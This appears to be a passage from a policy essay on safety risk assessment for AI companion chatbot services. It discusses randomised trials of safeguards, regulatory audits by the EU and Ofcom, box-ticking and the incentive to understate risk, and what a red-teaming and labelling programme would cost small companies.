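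A randomised trial deals with this problem. The company gives a safeguard to half of its users, chosen at random, and compares them with the other half over the same weeks. News, seasons and new users affect both groups alike, so a large difference between them probably comes from the safeguard.

Twitter used this method to test a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive post before sending it, and the prompted group posted slightly fewer offensive tweets. This is stronger evidence of cause than any of the figures above, but it covers only one small safeguard and one kind of harm. A prompt that gives an angry person time to think would not help the widow who writes to her companion at night.

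Trials on a social network can also underestimate an effect. If a prompt makes some people politer, the people they argue with may become politer too, including some in the comparison group. Private chats mostly avoid this problem because one user's conversation seldom affects another's, so a companion company is well placed to run good trials.

The ethical problem is greater, however. The start-up could hardly withhold a filter from half its users if it believed the filter might prevent a suicide. It could instead introduce the filter over eight weeks, giving it to another random eighth of users each week. Analysts could compare users who had the filter with those still waiting, and everyone would have it by the end. For a danger as serious as Sergeant Fit's, even eight weeks would be too long, and the company would have to accept weaker evidence.

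No known study has tested the whole cycle of risk profile, user research, indicators, red teaming and policy revision, either by assigning some companies to use it or by comparing companies that use it with similar ones that don't. The case for the full cycle rests on evidence about individual parts and on the reasoning that each practice supplies something the next one needs.

### What audits can add

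An audit can establish whether a company does what it claims. The EU requires the largest platforms to publish risk assessments and outside auditors' reports every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press built an AI search tool to help people compare them. In the UK, Ofcom can audit companies, interview staff and bring in an independent expert (Ofcom, *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*). Ofcom checked Snap's assessment against other evidence instead of relying on Snap's account.

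An audit can still fail to detect harm. ISO/IEC's example of a detailed test is whether a company reviews user complaints within its target time, but a company could answer every complaint within an hour and get most of them wrong. An auditor who also reviewed a random sample of those decisions again could estimate how many were wrong.

### Does self-assessment become box-ticking?

The Molly Rose Foundation accuses Meta of treating safety as a "largely reactive and tick-box undertaking". It also criticises Ofcom for being relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its risk assessments, provided the assessments met the legal standard. In June 2025 the foundation and 23 others warned that platforms could game their duties this way.

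The source of an assessment's evidence matters more than who writes it. A language model could write a good assessment from incident records, interviews and test results. Given only a list of features, it would write fluently about self-harm without mentioning the nine gallery characters that had coached users in it.

The ISO/IEC standard is more open to the criticism because a note to its definition of risk allows companies to express risk as uncertainty about whether they will implement their commitments. A company that took this note literally would look for ways its procedures might fail, and could finish the exercise without considering who might be harmed.

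The Partnership replies that the standard is a starting point. Sullivan told Tews that the 35 practices are examples and that the framework should evolve, and the Partnership has invited feedback for a forthcoming review. Ofcom insists on evidence that safeguards work and rejects assessments that lack it. This is the stronger reply because companies can ignore the Partnership's examples but cannot ignore a regulator. However, Ofcom's first-year findings, including that two-thirds of the records contained no names, are close to what the critics predicted.

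### Does honesty get punished?

A company that red-teams thoroughly and publishes its failure counts can look worse than a rival that barely tests. Risk ratings also give companies a reason to understate risk, because a high rating brings more obligations and bad publicity. Only one of 69 assessments rated the risk of suicide offences as high, which would be expected if companies were responding to that incentive.

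Ofcom softens the penalty by handling much of this in private. Companies send it full records but publish only summaries, if anything, and Snap corrected its ratings without Ofcom finding that it had broken the law. The Molly Rose Foundation thinks companies will learn from this leniency that they can understate their risks until someone objects. Both effects are possible, since a private second chance helps an honest company that made a mistake but also means few consequences for a dishonest one. Ofcom could reduce the conflict by reserving its harshest treatment for low ratings that a company's own evidence contradicts, and by treating a well-supported high rating as a sign of good work.

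### Can small companies afford it?

Large digital companies spend between $100 million and $5 billion on trust and safety, and most small and medium ones spend between $1 million and $5 million, according to the UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety*. The teams in that research ranged from 10 to 40,000 people.

Based on the figures given earlier, the start-up would need roughly 700 person-days a year for red teaming and labelling. Two red-team exercises, at Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days each, take 286 days, and labelling 10,000 conversations every quarter takes about 415 more. That is the work of three full-time people, or about 2% of the working time of a company with 150 employees. Repairs, computing and legal advice would add to the cost, but a company of this size could afford the programme. At a company with ten employees, the same work would take up about a third of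 all working time.

At the February webinar, someone asked whether users of small services deserve the same safety as everyone else. Sullivan answered that effort should be proportional to a company's capacity, so small companies may use a lighter assessment, but they are no less responsible for matching their practices to their risks. Badiei, the Partnership's head of outreach, added that modest benchmarks may persuade small companies to adopt the basics instead of giving up. Ofcom similarly describes its approach as "sophisticated for large firms, streamlined for smaller firms".

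These replies are reasonable about paperwork but less convincing about testing. The standard's lightest level includes no tests of safeguards, and a small companion service can do fatal harm. Regulators also investigate small services. Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi's age checks on the day it closed the Snapchat case. Novi's companion chatbot service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and at most 300,000 in the UK. A ten-person company with a similar product could skip the quarterly samples and formal maturity ratings, and use its limited time to test its safeguards against the one or two harms that could kill someone.
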